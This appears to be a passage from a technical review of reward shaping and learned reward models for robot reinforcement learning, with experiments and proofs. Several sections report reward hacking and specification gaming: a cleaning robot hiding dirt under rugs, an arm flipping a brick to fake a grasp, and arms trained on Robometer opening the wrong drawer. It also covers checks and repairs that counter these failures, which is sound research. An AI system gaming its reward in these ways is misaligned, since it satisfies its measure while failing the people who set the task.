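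On three of the real tasks, the researchers also removed the policy-invariant form of the reward. Average success fell from 85.0% to 41.3%, and the robots learned to reach nearly finished states and stay there. By contrast, the plain difference worked well in the humanoid experiments, but the humanoid had no task to finish and received a dense primary reward throughout. Tan and colleagues' derivation also concerns a reward consisting only of differences, so part of the drop may come from the loss of the completion reward rather than the missing γ.

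### When the success signal is learned too

To let the robot train without a person watching, Tan and colleagues give the completion reward whenever estimated progress reaches 0.95. The invariance proof takes this reward as given, so it shows that shaping preserves the behaviour that maximises the reward, which may differ from completing the task. An error below the threshold, such as rating an ordinary unfinished state at 0.7 instead of 0.5, can only slow learning. But if the model rates a part lying beside the slot at 0.96, the robot earns the completion reward for putting it there, and no form of shaping will correct this.

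Accuracy in judging success therefore matters more than accuracy in judging the steps before it. In a separate test with a slightly different rule, the model sorted 180 real attempts into successes, partial successes and failures with 92.8% accuracy. With one camera instead of several, accuracy fell to 83.9%, because the gripper could hide the object. Training without the single demonstration of the new task reduced the robots' success rate from 85.0% to 63.2%. Tan and colleagues found that the unadapted model sometimes rewarded poor actions and penalised good ones.

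The proof also assumes that an attempt never ends. For attempts that do end, Grześ requires the final potential to be zero, but the formula doesn't set it to zero. If the learning algorithm treats a time limit as a real ending, the robot above the slot can therefore do better by holding the part on its last move than by trying to insert it.

Lee and colleagues measured what a learned success signal costs. They started from a policy trained on demonstrations and improved it by reinforcement learning on a real WidowX arm. The only reward came at the end of each episode, either from a person or from a model:

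| Source of the reward | Moving a toy onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the gaps between the person and RoboReward could be partly due to chance. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, Google DeepMind's general model for reasoning about robots, was less accurate on the scored test videos, and training with its scores produced worse policies. The learned score replaces the primary reward instead of adding to it, so policy invariance doesn't apply here.

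Lee and colleagues found that, in simulation, models that predicted a graded progress score trained robots almost as well as the simulator's true success signal. A model that predicted only success or failure did significantly worse, even though the true signal was also binary. This may be because a small misjudgement changes a graded score only slightly but can flip a success-or-failure prediction, making it wrong by the full reward.

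Liang and colleagues used Robometer to detect when an attempt had succeeded and should end, so people only had to reset the scene. The general-purpose robot policy π₀ improved from 20% to 85% success on one task within 45 minutes. With RoboReward instead, it reached 55%, partly because RoboReward sometimes gave its highest score to attempts that handled the wrong object. On a two-stage task, where the detector also triggered the move to the second stage, Robometer raised success from 20% to 70% and RoboReward brought no improvement. Robometer can still miss failures that a camera doesn't show, such as a weak grip, and it was not trained to recognise unsafe states.

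### Potentials from comparisons of images

The method in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* needs no demonstrations. It draws pairs of images from the robot's own experience and asks a vision-language model which image is closer to a goal described in words. A small network gives each image a score g, and training adjusts the scores so that

P(image 1 is closer) = e^g₁/(e^g₁ + e^g₂)

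matches the answers as well as possible. The potential is 0.9/(1 + e^−g), or zero in a final state. Its upper limit of 0.9 is below the goal reward of 1, so a move that completes the task always brings a positive total reward.

The researchers rely on existing theorems for policy invariance instead of proving it again. Whenever the potential changes, they recalculate the rewards of all stored moves, which keeps old and new experience consistent, but the robot's value estimates take a while to catch up. The success signal comes from the simulator, so mistakes by the vision-language model affect only the shaping.

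Those mistakes were frequent. The researchers used small models that run on a single graphics processor, and tested them on pairs of images with known answers, where guessing would give an accuracy of about 50%. On four simulated tabletop tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, accuracy was between 48% and 59%, and the model picked the second image at least 80% of the time. On three tasks in a simulated kitchen, a different model reached 60% to 75%.

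Even so, robots with this potential learned faster than a primary-only control on the five tasks where accuracy was above chance, and slightly faster on the two where it wasn't. Each result is an average of five runs. A comparison method added the learned score directly to the same sparse reward. It helped about as much on two tasks but interfered with learning on three others. The theory predicts this difference, because errors in a directly added reward can change which behaviour is best.

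To isolate the effect of wrong answers, the researchers replaced the vision-language model with a program that knew the right answer and gave it a fixed percentage of the time. They trained 20 robots at each level on a door-opening task. Learning was clearly faster once at least 60% of the answers were right. With mostly wrong answers, robots tended to do worse than the control early in training, because the potential steered them away from the door. They recovered, and even robots given only wrong answers ended up ahead of the control, possibly because the misleading reward still made them explore more widely.

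### Potentials written as short programs

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pixels*, use five demonstrations per task but avoid learning from raw images. Their method, FLORA, tracks points on the gripper, the object and the target in three dimensions and expresses their positions relative to the object. A language model then writes a short program that calculates a potential from these positions, and a numerical search sets the constants in the program. The method scores each program on the demonstrations by three measures:

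- whether it identifies the current stage of the task
- whether the potential rises over time
- how often the shaping reward is at least zero

The language model revises the best programs, as in Eureka, but no robot has to train during the search. The search takes one to eight hours per task.

Xu and colleagues also changed the shaping itself. In potential-based shaping, a robot that lifts an object and drops it at the end receives nearly the same total as one that never touched it, because the potential falls back to its starting level. They found that this made learning unstable on long tasks. They therefore added a memory, m, which records the highest of several progress levels the robot has reached and never decreases. The added reward is

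F = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + [γΨ(m′) − Ψ(m)]

where Ψ(m) is the sum of the bonuses for all levels up to m.

The proof of policy invariance has two steps. First, if the memory counts as part of the state, then Φ(s) + Ψ(m) is an ordinary potential, and the original theorem applies. Second, the memory affects neither the robot's movements nor the primary reward, so the best achievable return from (s, m) is the same as from s alone. A policy that is optimal with the memory and the added reward is therefore optimal in the original task.

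Once the robot stops reaching new levels, each further step subtracts (1 − γ)Ψ(m) from its reward, and in an endless task these deductions eventually cancel all the bonuses. The memory therefore gives lasting credit to a robot that dropped the object only if the episode ends before then. The theorem doesn't cover such episodes. A leftover term remains, as in Grześ's analysis, and it could make a safe partial success more attractive than a risky attempt to finish.

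On a real Franka arm, Xu and colleagues compared FLORA with a sparse reward from a learned success classifier and with ReWiND, an earlier progress model. All three used the same learning algorithm. Each entry is the number of successes in 20 trials:

| Task and training time | Sparse | ReWiND | FLORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a box, 20 minutes | 0 | 8 | 20 |
| Inserting a peg, 20 minutes | 0 | 5 | 20 |
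| Inserting a peg, 60 minutes | 8 | 20 | 20 |
| Unscrewing a bulb, 60 minutes | 0 | 0 | 9 |

The robots trained only on the sparse reward serve as a control. They made late progress on the peg task, which shows that shaping saved time but wasn't necessary for learning it. The classifier defines success here, so the guarantee again holds only when the classifier is right. The researchers then reused the box program unchanged for new positions, a different camera angle and two new boxes. After 30 minutes of training, robots succeeded in 15 to 20 of 20 trials. They never succeeded with the sparse reward, and ReWiND did well only after a small change of position, when it reached 10 successes.

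Programs seem to score failed attempts more accurately than neural networks trained on the same few successes. Xu and colleagues replaced the program with a network that received the same tracked points. On successful runs, the network's output correlated slightly better with time (0.99 instead of 0.97), but its agreement with the true ranking of good and bad attempts was lower (0.60 instead of 0.80). The quality of the demonstrations mattered too. On a lever-pulling task, three clumsy demonstrations out of five did little harm. When all five were clumsy, the ranking score for new positions fell from 0.92 to 0.13, although the potential still rose perfectly with time.

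FLORA also assumes that good attempts always move forward. If a peg jams, the robot has to pull it partly out, and the potential penalises this. The penalty doesn't change the optimal policy, but it can make a robot less likely to discover the recovery. The same problem affects tasks that can be done in several orders, such as attaching four table legs, if all the demonstrations use one order.

### Rewards from the robot's own successes

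*Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* describes a method that uses neither a pretrained progress model nor a description of the task. The program sorts the robot's past attempts into successes and failures. It then rewards actions that were more common in the successes:

r = r_primary + λ · clip(log(w⁺/w⁻))

Here w⁺ is how often successful attempts included this action in this state at this step, and w⁻ is the same frequency for failed attempts. The clip function keeps the logarithm between −β and β, and λ is a weight. Counting exact states is impossible with camera images, so a neural network estimates the probability f that a state and action come from a success, and the program uses log(f/(1 − f)). If β is larger than 1.39, the auxiliary reward is 1.39λ when f = 0.8, zero when f = 0.5 and −1.39λ when f = 0.2.

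This reward is not potential-based, but the researchers prove that any policy that maximises it also maximises the primary reward, provided that actions have fully predictable results and the program counts exact states. An action that never occurred in a success earns −λβ, the lowest possible amount. From any point on a successful path, the robot can repeat the rest of that path, because the same actions have the same results, and earn at least −λβ per step plus the reward for success. If it leaves the successful paths for good and fails, it earns exactly −λβ per step and no reward for success, which is always worse.

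Both conditions matter. If results depend on chance, one lucky success can make a dangerous shortcut look good. The practical version also trains one network for all steps. In the proof, a robot that lingers on a successful path soon gets the minimum reward, because it is in the right place at the wrong time. A network that ignores the time might keep rewarding it, which would bring back the waiting problem. Continued training offers some protection, because attempts that linger and fail are added to the failure data and lower the estimate for the states where the robot lingered.

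The method improved existing policies on 16 simulated kitchen tasks from the LIBERO benchmark and three from RoboCasa, with three random seeds each. Final success was above 80% on each group of LIBERO tasks. It reached about 90% on RoboCasa, where robots with only the primary reward, or with other forms of shaping, did not improve. On four tasks where π₀ initially succeeded 10% to 30% of the time, training with the method took about half as many steps to reach 90% success as training with the primary reward alone.

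They also tried three tasks on a real WidowX arm, with a person judging success. All three policies succeeded more than 80% of the time, whereas the primary reward alone brought no improvement on two of the tasks. The proof's conditions don't hold in these tests, because a real arm never repeats a movement exactly.

The method needs some successes to learn from, so the researchers either supplied demonstrations or started with policies that already worked occasionally. On two simulated tasks with 200 demonstrations, it did no better than GAIL, an older imitation method that rewards resemblance to the demonstrations and ignores the primary reward. Failures were also useful, since robots learned more slowly when the researchers weakened the penalty for repeating mistakes by mixing successful attempts into the set of failures.

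## How shaping changes what a robot does

An added reward can change a robot's behaviour in four ways:

- It can make a different behaviour optimal, as it did for Randløv and Alstrøm's circling bicycle.
- It can leave the optimum unchanged but affect which policy the robot has learned by the time training stops.
- It can change the manner in which the robot does the task, such as its gait or route, without changing how often it succeeds.
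- It can make one kind of failure more common while also raising the success rate. This can happen if most of the robot's earlier attempts failed in some other way.

The remedy for unwanted behaviour depends on its cause. If the added reward has created a new optimum, further training will only make the robot better at the wrong behaviour. If the robot hasn't finished learning, more training or a different algorithm may be enough.

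### What a control can show

To attribute any of these changes to the added reward, researchers need a control trained only on the primary reward, because a robot can get stuck in a loop or develop an odd gait without any shaping. Any further training also changes a policy to some extent, so the control has to start from the same policy and train for just as long with the same algorithm. Researchers need to run both versions several times and use a measure of behaviour that is separate from the training rewards.

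The control can help researchers tell whether shaping has created a new optimum or the shaped robot just hasn't finished learning. They can calculate the shaped return of the control's policy, even though the control never received the auxiliary reward. If this is higher than the shaped robot's return, the shaped robot hasn't found the best behaviour for its reward. If it is lower, the shaped reward does favour the shaped robot's behaviour over the control's.

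### The arm that flipped a brick

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. Each attempt lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. The primary reward was 1 per step once the bricks were stacked. The auxiliary rewards included 0.125 for having the fingers near the first brick and 0.25 for holding it at least 3 centimetres above the table.

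The researchers saw several unexpected failures while designing these rewards. In one version, the program calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick, and the arm learned to flip the brick over, presumably because this raised that point high enough to count as a grasp. In another, the arm picked the brick up in a way that made stacking impossible. In a third, it held the brick without stacking it, because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began.

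Holding the brick instead of stacking it resembles the waiting that a progress model can reward. With the amounts above, holding the brick earns 0.25 per step and a finished stack earns 1. If a failed attempt earns nothing and the few steps in between don't matter, trying is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 25% of the time. A skilled arm should therefore stack the bricks, but an arm that is still learning does better by holding on. The arm may have kept holding the brick because it hadn't finished learning, rather than because the shaped reward had made holding the best behaviour, though Popov and colleagues didn't test this.

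Arms trained on the primary reward alone made no progress from the normal starting position, so they don't show how an unshaped arm would have gripped the brick. When attempts started at random points along the path of an already trained controller, arms with only the primary reward learned to stack reliably in every run, within a million steps. These arms could serve as a control, although the path they start from may also influence how they learn to grip.

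### Thirty designers and a simple grid

Popov and colleagues were experts who found their mistakes by watching the robot. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, measured how often experts make such mistakes and fail to correct them. They recruited 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, more than half of them PhD students. Each had an hour to train an agent in a small grid world much like Niekum's, where the agent must drink before it can eat. The agent's task score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry.

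Participants chose the learning algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. They received $40, plus $10 if their agent finished in the top ten. Every available algorithm could learn from the plain task score, but 97% of participants shaped the reward.

Booth and colleagues checked whether a reward had created a new optimum by calculating the best policy for it and comparing that policy's task score with the score of the best policy for the plain reward. This comparison serves the same purpose as a primary-only control, without the uncertainty of training. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the submitted rewards led to the right behaviour, but only 47% did when the two were in opposite corners. So 53% of the experts had submitted a reward that failed to specify the task in at least one layout.

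One participant's sensible-looking reward can make it best for the agent to stay at the water and go hungry. The reward was −0.05 when the agent was both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 when it was only one of these, and 1 when it was neither. By a rough calculation that ignores discounting, an agent that stays at the water and drinks earns about 0.5 per step. If the food is three steps away, walking back and forth earns about 0.6. If it is nine steps away, the agent has a 61% chance of becoming thirsty again on the way, and walking back and forth earns only about 0.4, less than staying at the water.

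Most participants (83%) set their values by judging how good each situation was, and only 30% mentioned how reward would add up over time. Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the faulty rewards.

The study also examined agents that were still learning. The researchers took 107 rewards that participants had tried and that had the right optimum, at least in the easy layouts, and trained agents on each with four algorithms. With one of these rewards, the agent was fed for about 46 steps per episode on average while training with DDQN, but almost never while training with A2C. How well a reward worked with one algorithm was a poor guide to how well it worked with another, and the plain task reward worked best for two of the four algorithms.

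Twenty-two participants tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts. Of these, 15 (68%) had earlier tried a reward that did better with at least one of three standard algorithms. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting. Their criterion is easy to meet, since the earlier reward only had to average four more fed steps per episode, and they did not take into account which algorithm the participant had chosen.

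### A cleaning robot that hid the dirt

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a case where a control would have been particularly useful. A simulated robot on a floor of 25 squares can carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug. A cheap sensor counts the squares that don't look dirty. The robot trained on changes in this count, plus a potential-based reward for approaching the dirt or the bin.

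After 500 episodes, the robot had a sensor score of 23 out of a possible 24 but had delivered no dirt to the bin. It had covered two of the four patches. Covering a patch raises the sensor score as much as picking it up does, and the robot can then go straight to the next patch without a trip to the bin.

The potential-based reward can't have made rugs attractive, because it doesn't change which behaviour is optimal under the sensor reward. It may have helped the robot find the rugs sooner, but Osei didn't train a robot without it, so its effect on learning is unknown.

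Osei then added a penalty of 2 for covering dirt or still holding it at the end of the episode. In this environment, the rise in the sensor score always equals the number of deliveries plus the number of penalised events, so the penalty applies to exactly the events that raise the score without a delivery. The new robot used no rugs and delivered two of the four patches. It also trained for 800 episodes and learned partly from demonstrations of proper cleaning, so the penalty may not account for all of the change. Osei describes the robot as never abandoning dirt, but the reported totals include one penalised event, which means it was still holding some when the episode ended.

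### When success and failure rise together

A cleaning robot that hides dirt fails at its task, and checking the bin reveals the failure. Checking the result would also reveal the failure in an example from *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), where a vision-language model evaluated an agent's attempts at a nut-assembly task. The model often classified attempts as successful too early, and the reward it gave rose during training although the agent never completed the task.

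Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, found that a rising success rate can hide a change in a robot's behaviour. In their task, a simulated robot arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Their starting policy, trained on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test attempts. In another 14.1%, it failed and pulled the partly open upper drawer more than 2 centimetres further out. Luo and colleagues call these *wrong-object failures*. In most of the remaining 68.7%, the robot made little progress.

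They fine-tuned this policy for 5,040 attempts per run. At the end of each attempt, the robot received the success probability that Robometer, the progress model by Liang and colleagues, estimated from eight images. In the control runs, the robot instead received the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer was open. Other runs used the learned model RoboReward, or the training recipe published with Robometer, which pays for progress at every step and ends the attempt when Robometer detects success. The table gives the changes in percentage points:

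| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The first and last rows average five runs each, and the others average three. Wrong-object failures rose by 9.2 to 13.5 points in every run with Robometer, and changed by −0.4 to +4.1 points with true completion. Without the control, the wrong-object failures might have seemed an unavoidable side effect of learning to pull drawers more often.

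Luo and colleagues then ran the policies on a real Franka arm without further training, with 120 trials for each condition. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% before fine-tuning to 24.2% after fine-tuning with Robometer and 10.0% with true completion. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and 20.0% with true completion.

### Why an accurate model still misled the robot

Robometer looked accurate before training. Luo and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.850 on the starting policy's attempts. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5.

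This figure averages over two very different groups of failures. Robometer had an AUROC of 0.914 when distinguishing successes from ordinary failures, but only 0.539 when distinguishing them from wrong-object failures. Ordinary failures made up 352 of the 424 failures, so they dominated the average:

(352 × 0.914 + 72 × 0.539)/424 = 0.850

Robometer's scores depended on whether the robot was opening a drawer, but little on which one. When the researchers changed the instruction to name the top drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that had opened the middle one.

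Luo and colleagues explain the effect on training with a standard formula. If the goal is to maximise the average score minus a penalty of strength β for departing from the starting policy, the best policy multiplies the initial probability of each attempt by exp(score/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

For example, take the starting policy's three outcomes, give them invented scores of 0.6, 0.55 and 0.1, and set β to 0.5:

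| Outcome | Initial share | Score | Share × exp(score/0.5) | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.6 | 0.571 | 31% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.55 | 0.424 | 23% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.1 | 0.839 | 46% |

Successes score highest, but wrong-object failures also become more common. Light optimisation increases the share of any outcome that scores above the average for all attempts, which is about 0.25 here. Ordinary failures pull this average down, so the shares of successes and wrong-object failures both rise as the share of ordinary failures falls. Robometer's actual average scores were 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 for all attempts.

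The result of heavier optimisation depends more on which outcome has the highest scores. In a simpler version of the drawer experiment, where training could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of noise to feed into the policy, wrong-object failures often had the highest scores. In one run, these failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts, while successes fell from 12 to 4.

The formula describes only a shift among things the robot already does, but fine-tuning can also teach it new movements. With β chosen to match the actual rise in Robometer's score, the formula predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. The actual increases, averaged over eight runs, were 10.0 and 10.2 points.

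### A check before training and a repair

Since the formula needs only the starting policy's attempts, Luo and colleagues turned it into a check that takes place before training:

1. Run the starting policy and label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
2. Score every attempt with the learned reward.
3. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the attempts they could replace.

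If the wrong-object failures score higher, training will probably make them more common. The check took 120 to 512 attempts, far fewer than the 5,040 in one training run.

Choosing the right attempts for step 3 requires knowing something about the policy. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block and ignore another cube. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so stacking the wrong cube usually replaced stacking the right one. These two outcomes therefore had to be compared with each other rather than with the average of all attempts. The researchers tested three arrangements of cubes and predicted trouble in only one. Training with Robometer raised the rate of wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and lowered it from 18% to zero in the other two.

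The check predicted correctly in all nine studies, and in seven of them it did so before training. However, it can detect only failures that somebody has thought to label. A designer who had never considered the upper drawer would have counted those attempts as ordinary failures.

The repair changes the images that Robometer scores. After each simulated attempt, the program puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started and renders the images again. A robot that opens the upper drawer gets no credit, because the drawer looks untouched. With these images, success on the drawer task rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, about the same as with true completion. On the real arm, wrong-object failures were 10.8%. In the problematic stacking arrangement, they fell from 20% to zero.

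Rendering the images again without moving the objects back didn't help, so the improvement came from the reset. On the drawer task, withholding the reward whenever another object moved didn't work, because successful attempts also nudge the other drawers. The repair requires a simulator during training, and it only stops the robot from getting credit for moving the wrong object. It wouldn't help if the robot blocked the camera or gripped the correct drawer in a way that damaged it.

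### If the learned reward is added to the true one

These experiments replaced the completion signal with the learned reward, so they don't directly measure the effect of an auxiliary reward. The formula gives some idea of what would happen if the two were added. The next table uses the same invented scores and β, with a completion reward of 1 for success. The second group of rows assumes the robot initially succeeds in only 1% of attempts, with wrong-object failures still at 14.1%.

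| Initial success | Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17.2% | Completion only | 61% | 7% | 33% |
| 17.2% | Completion plus learned score | 77% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% | Completion only | 7% | 13% | 80% |
| 1% | Completion plus learned score | 14% | 25% | 61% |

For the robot that already succeeds fairly often, the learned score greatly increases success but causes about one more wrong-object failure per hundred attempts than the control. For the robot that rarely succeeds, it doubles success but also nearly doubles wrong-object failures. The completion reward does little to prevent these failures when the robot hardly ever receives it, which is also when designers most want an auxiliary reward. With more training, success should become common enough for the completion reward to reduce wrong-object failures again, but training may stop before then.

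In an experiment close to this case, Luo and colleagues started from a different policy and multiplied Robometer's score by the output of a *verifier*, a simple classifier trained on the simulator's record of successes and failures. Success rose by 15.5 points and wrong-object failures fell by 0.6. With Robometer alone, success rose by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures rose by 3.8. The verifier alone did just as well as the product, so it was evidently the verifier that prevented the rise in wrong-object failures, and Robometer added no measurable benefit.

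### Hackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when optimising one reward is sure not to reduce another. They call two rewards *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. A robot that switches from π to π′ then does better on the first reward and worse on the second.

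"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" proves that, for almost any two rewards, some change of policy increases the return under one and decreases it under the other. If the robot may choose its actions with any probabilities, the only exceptions, called unhackable pairs, are those that rank all policies in the same order and those in which one reward gives every policy the same return. This is because a policy's return depends linearly on how often it takes each action in each state, so each reward has a fixed direction in which changing these frequencies increases the return fastest. If those directions differ for two rewards, some small change in the frequencies increases one return and decreases the other. Considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't prevent this, because they still leave room for small changes in every direction.

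Potential-based rewards preserve the ranking of policies because they change every policy's expected return by the same amount. Any added reward that changes the ranking of even two policies makes the shaped reward hackable with respect to the primary reward, unless the shaped or primary reward gives every policy the same return.

There are exceptions if the robot can choose from only a finite list of policies. Suppose somebody wants a robot to clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and values each room at 1. A reward of 1 for the attic and 1 for the bedroom is incomplete but unhackable, because no choice of rooms that it ranks higher is worse for that person. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, since it ranks cleaning just the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. Skalse and colleagues proved that a useful exception exists for every finite list. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*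 (2026) makes a small correction to this result by requiring that the policies' action frequencies not all lie on a single line.

The definition is very strict. It counts disagreements between policies that training would never reach, and tiny differences count as much as large ones. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward won't necessarily lead to hacking. They suggest using learned rewards to help learn a policy, rather than to specify what the robot should do. People should then test the policy before using it, they suggest.

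Luo and colleagues report that Fluri and colleagues (2025) found that a reward model with a low prediction error can still produce a policy with high regret, meaning its return falls far short of the best possible. For example, suppose a robot drops a part beside its slot in 1% of the recorded attempts, and the model scores these attempts 0.9 instead of 0. If the model scores everything else correctly, its average error is only 0.009. But a robot that learns to drop the part beside the slot every time receives 0.9 for each attempt, when the correct score is 0.

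*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) describes a related approach by Laidlaw and colleagues, which assumes that the learned and true rewards are correlated in the situations a reference policy encounters. The two rewards may still differ by any amount in situations this policy never reaches, and training may take the robot there. In this approach, reward hacking means that the trained policy earns less true reward than the reference policy. By that definition, the robot that opened more wrong drawers wasn't hacking its reward, because it also completed its task more often.

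### What the outer loop can't detect

An outer loop that chooses or adjusts auxiliary rewards has the same gap if it scores candidates only on the primary objective. It gives the same score to two rewards that lead to equal success but different kinds of failure, and it scores the reward with the worse failures higher if that reward also leads to slightly more success.

On the real arm, success rates were 17.5% after training with Robometer, 18.3% with the repaired images and 20.0% with true completion. With 120 trials each, the differences are small enough to be due to chance, so a search based on success rate could have chosen any of the three. Yet wrong-object failures were more than twice as common with Robometer as with either of the other two.

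Even a perfect measure of the primary objective doesn't remove the problem. The completion reward depended only on the middle drawer. Across eight control runs, the share of attempts in which the robot succeeded but also pulled the upper drawer open rose by 3.7 percentage points. Those attempts count as full successes, so an outer loop could penalise them only if the designer measured the upper drawer's movement and included it in the score. Testing more candidates or training them for longer wouldn't help.

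### When the change is an improvement

The control shows what the added reward changed, but the control's behaviour isn't necessarily what the designer wants. In Jeon and colleagues' humanoid, for example, shaping corrected inward-turned legs and falls in fast turns. The designers had wanted a normal gait, but their baseline reward didn't specify one.

In Singh and colleagues' boxes experiment, a reward for opening boxes changed what the agent did, and it ate more often. Popov and colleagues acknowledge that shaping usually alters the solution, but note that the change can be harmless. Without shaping, their arm never learned to stack bricks from the normal starting position.

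Skalse and colleagues' theorem shows that two rewards rank some policies differently, but it does not establish which reward is right. The designer may prefer the shaped reward's ranking. For example, if the primary reward counts only whether the middle drawer is open, adding a penalty for disturbing the other drawers makes the shaped reward hackable with respect to the primary reward. Most people would still prefer a robot that leaves the other drawers alone.

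Learned rewards can also improve a robot's behaviour in ways nobody specified. In the two stacking arrangements where the check predicted no trouble, training with Robometer eliminated wrong-cube stacks and raised success to 88% and 84%. One of these arrangements matched the problematic one except that the two cubes had swapped places.

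## Adding a learned signal without giving up the primary objective

A designer who has a learned progress score can reward the robot for changes in it, as Tan and colleagues did, without changing which behaviour is best. Many other learned signals don't fit this form. A bonus for novelty depends on everything the robot has seen before, a person's advice is often about actions rather than states, and a language model may write almost any reward formula. Researchers have tried two ways of using such signals safely. One converts the signal into a form that doesn't change which policies are best. The other keeps the signal but constrains learning so that the robot can't pursue it at the expense of its task.

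### Learning a potential from advice

Harutyunyan and colleagues let the designer write advice as an ordinary reward f(s, a), such as 1 for every move right or down. Their program learns a second value function, Φ(s, a), alongside the robot's own. It trains Φ on −f and uses the latest values as a changing potential:

F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′, a′) − Φₜ(s, a)

Once Φ is accurate, Φ(s, a) equals −f(s, a) plus the average of γΦ(s′, a′). F therefore equals f on average, so the robot receives the designer's advice. The argument that Φ becomes accurate assumes that Φ is learned much faster than the robot's main value function.

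Harutyunyan and colleagues claimed that this method leaves the optimal policy unchanged if Φ starts at zero. They tested it on a simulated cart that had to balance a pole for up to 10,000 steps, with advice to push in the direction the pole was leaning. When every learner used the same discount factor, the cart kept the pole up by the end of training for about 8,660 steps with this method, 6,360 with the advice added directly to the reward, and 5,110 with the primary reward alone.

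Behboudian and colleagues found that the claim relies on the wrong potential. Before the program compares actions, it adds a potential back to the shaped values. Harutyunyan and colleagues used the starting potential, which was zero, so the shaped values did not change. But the rewards added from time t onwards sum to −Φₜ(s, a), so the program has to add back the current potential. The starting potential is correct only for the robot's first move.

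Without the correction, a potential that reproduces the advice perfectly also has any harmful effects of the advice, as the three-state example shows. Suppose the advice is a reward of 0.5 for moving from A to B, and the robot currently loops between the two. The learned potential in B is then −2.37 for going back and 0 for going to the goal. The shaped values are 2.37 for going back and 1 for the goal, so the robot keeps looping, just as it does when the designer adds the 0.5 directly. The correction adds the current potentials to these values, which changes them to 0 and 1, so the robot goes to the goal.

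Behboudian and colleagues confirmed this on a 2-by-2 grid with an "expert" that rewarded moves away from the goal. The corrected method converged to the shortest route, but the original did not, even with more random exploration. However, when the expert rewarded moves towards the goal, learning was slower with the corrected method than with no advice. They attribute this to the potential, Φ, which positive advice makes more and more negative, so that the correction subtracts more from an advised action than the earlier shaping rewards added.

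They therefore proposed *policy invariant explicit shaping*, or PIES, which doesn't change the reward at all. The robot learns Q from the primary reward and Φ from the negated advice, and picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. After that, the advice has no effect, so the robot will find the optimal policy if its learning algorithm would normally do so in the remaining time. The advice never enters Q, so the robot doesn't have to unlearn it later, as it would if the fading weight were inside the reward.

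PIES found the shortest route on the small grid despite the bad advice. With good advice, it learned faster than the control on the 20-by-20 grid and on a cart-pole task. But the researchers chose C to suit the advice, so on the small grid the bad expert's influence lasted 5 episodes and the good expert's lasted 50. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good can't make this choice in advance.

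### Intrinsic rewards that the robot pays back

Intrinsic rewards for novelty can change the best behaviour by making it worthwhile to keep exploring. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, describe a known case in which an agent with a reward for unpredictable events kept watching a screen of random images. Their remedy, *Generalized Reward Matching* (GRM), works like a loan. The program pays each bonus in full and takes it back later with interest:

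F′ₜ = Fₜ − Σ_{i≤t} γ^{i−t} m_{t,i} Fᵢ

Here Fᵢ is the bonus from step i, and m_{t,i} is the fraction of it that the program takes back at step t. The fractions for each bonus must add up to 1 by the end of the episode, and the program can't take a bonus back before giving it. The factor γ^{i−t} makes up for discounting. With γ = 0.99, if the program takes back a bonus of 1 ten steps later, it subtracts 1.11.

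Later deductions fully offset every bonus the robot has yet to earn, so future bonuses add nothing to its return. The only other deductions still to come are for bonuses it has already received, and its actions can't change their discounted value. The best action for the primary reward is therefore still the best action when the bonuses are included.

The proof assumes that episodes end and that a bonus doesn't depend on what the robot does afterwards. Most novelty bonuses meet the second assumption, but bonuses for *empowerment*, which measures how much influence the robot's actions have over future states, generally don't. Forbes and colleagues also prove that GRM can express any potential-based reward that meets their condition for preserving the optimal policies.

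They tested GRM on a small grid where an agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The bonus for visiting a square was 0.025 the first time, half that the second time, a third the third time, and so on. With γ = 0.995, waiting one step costs the agent at most 0.005 of the goal reward, but staying on a new square for a second step earns 0.0125. The bonus therefore encourages dawdling:

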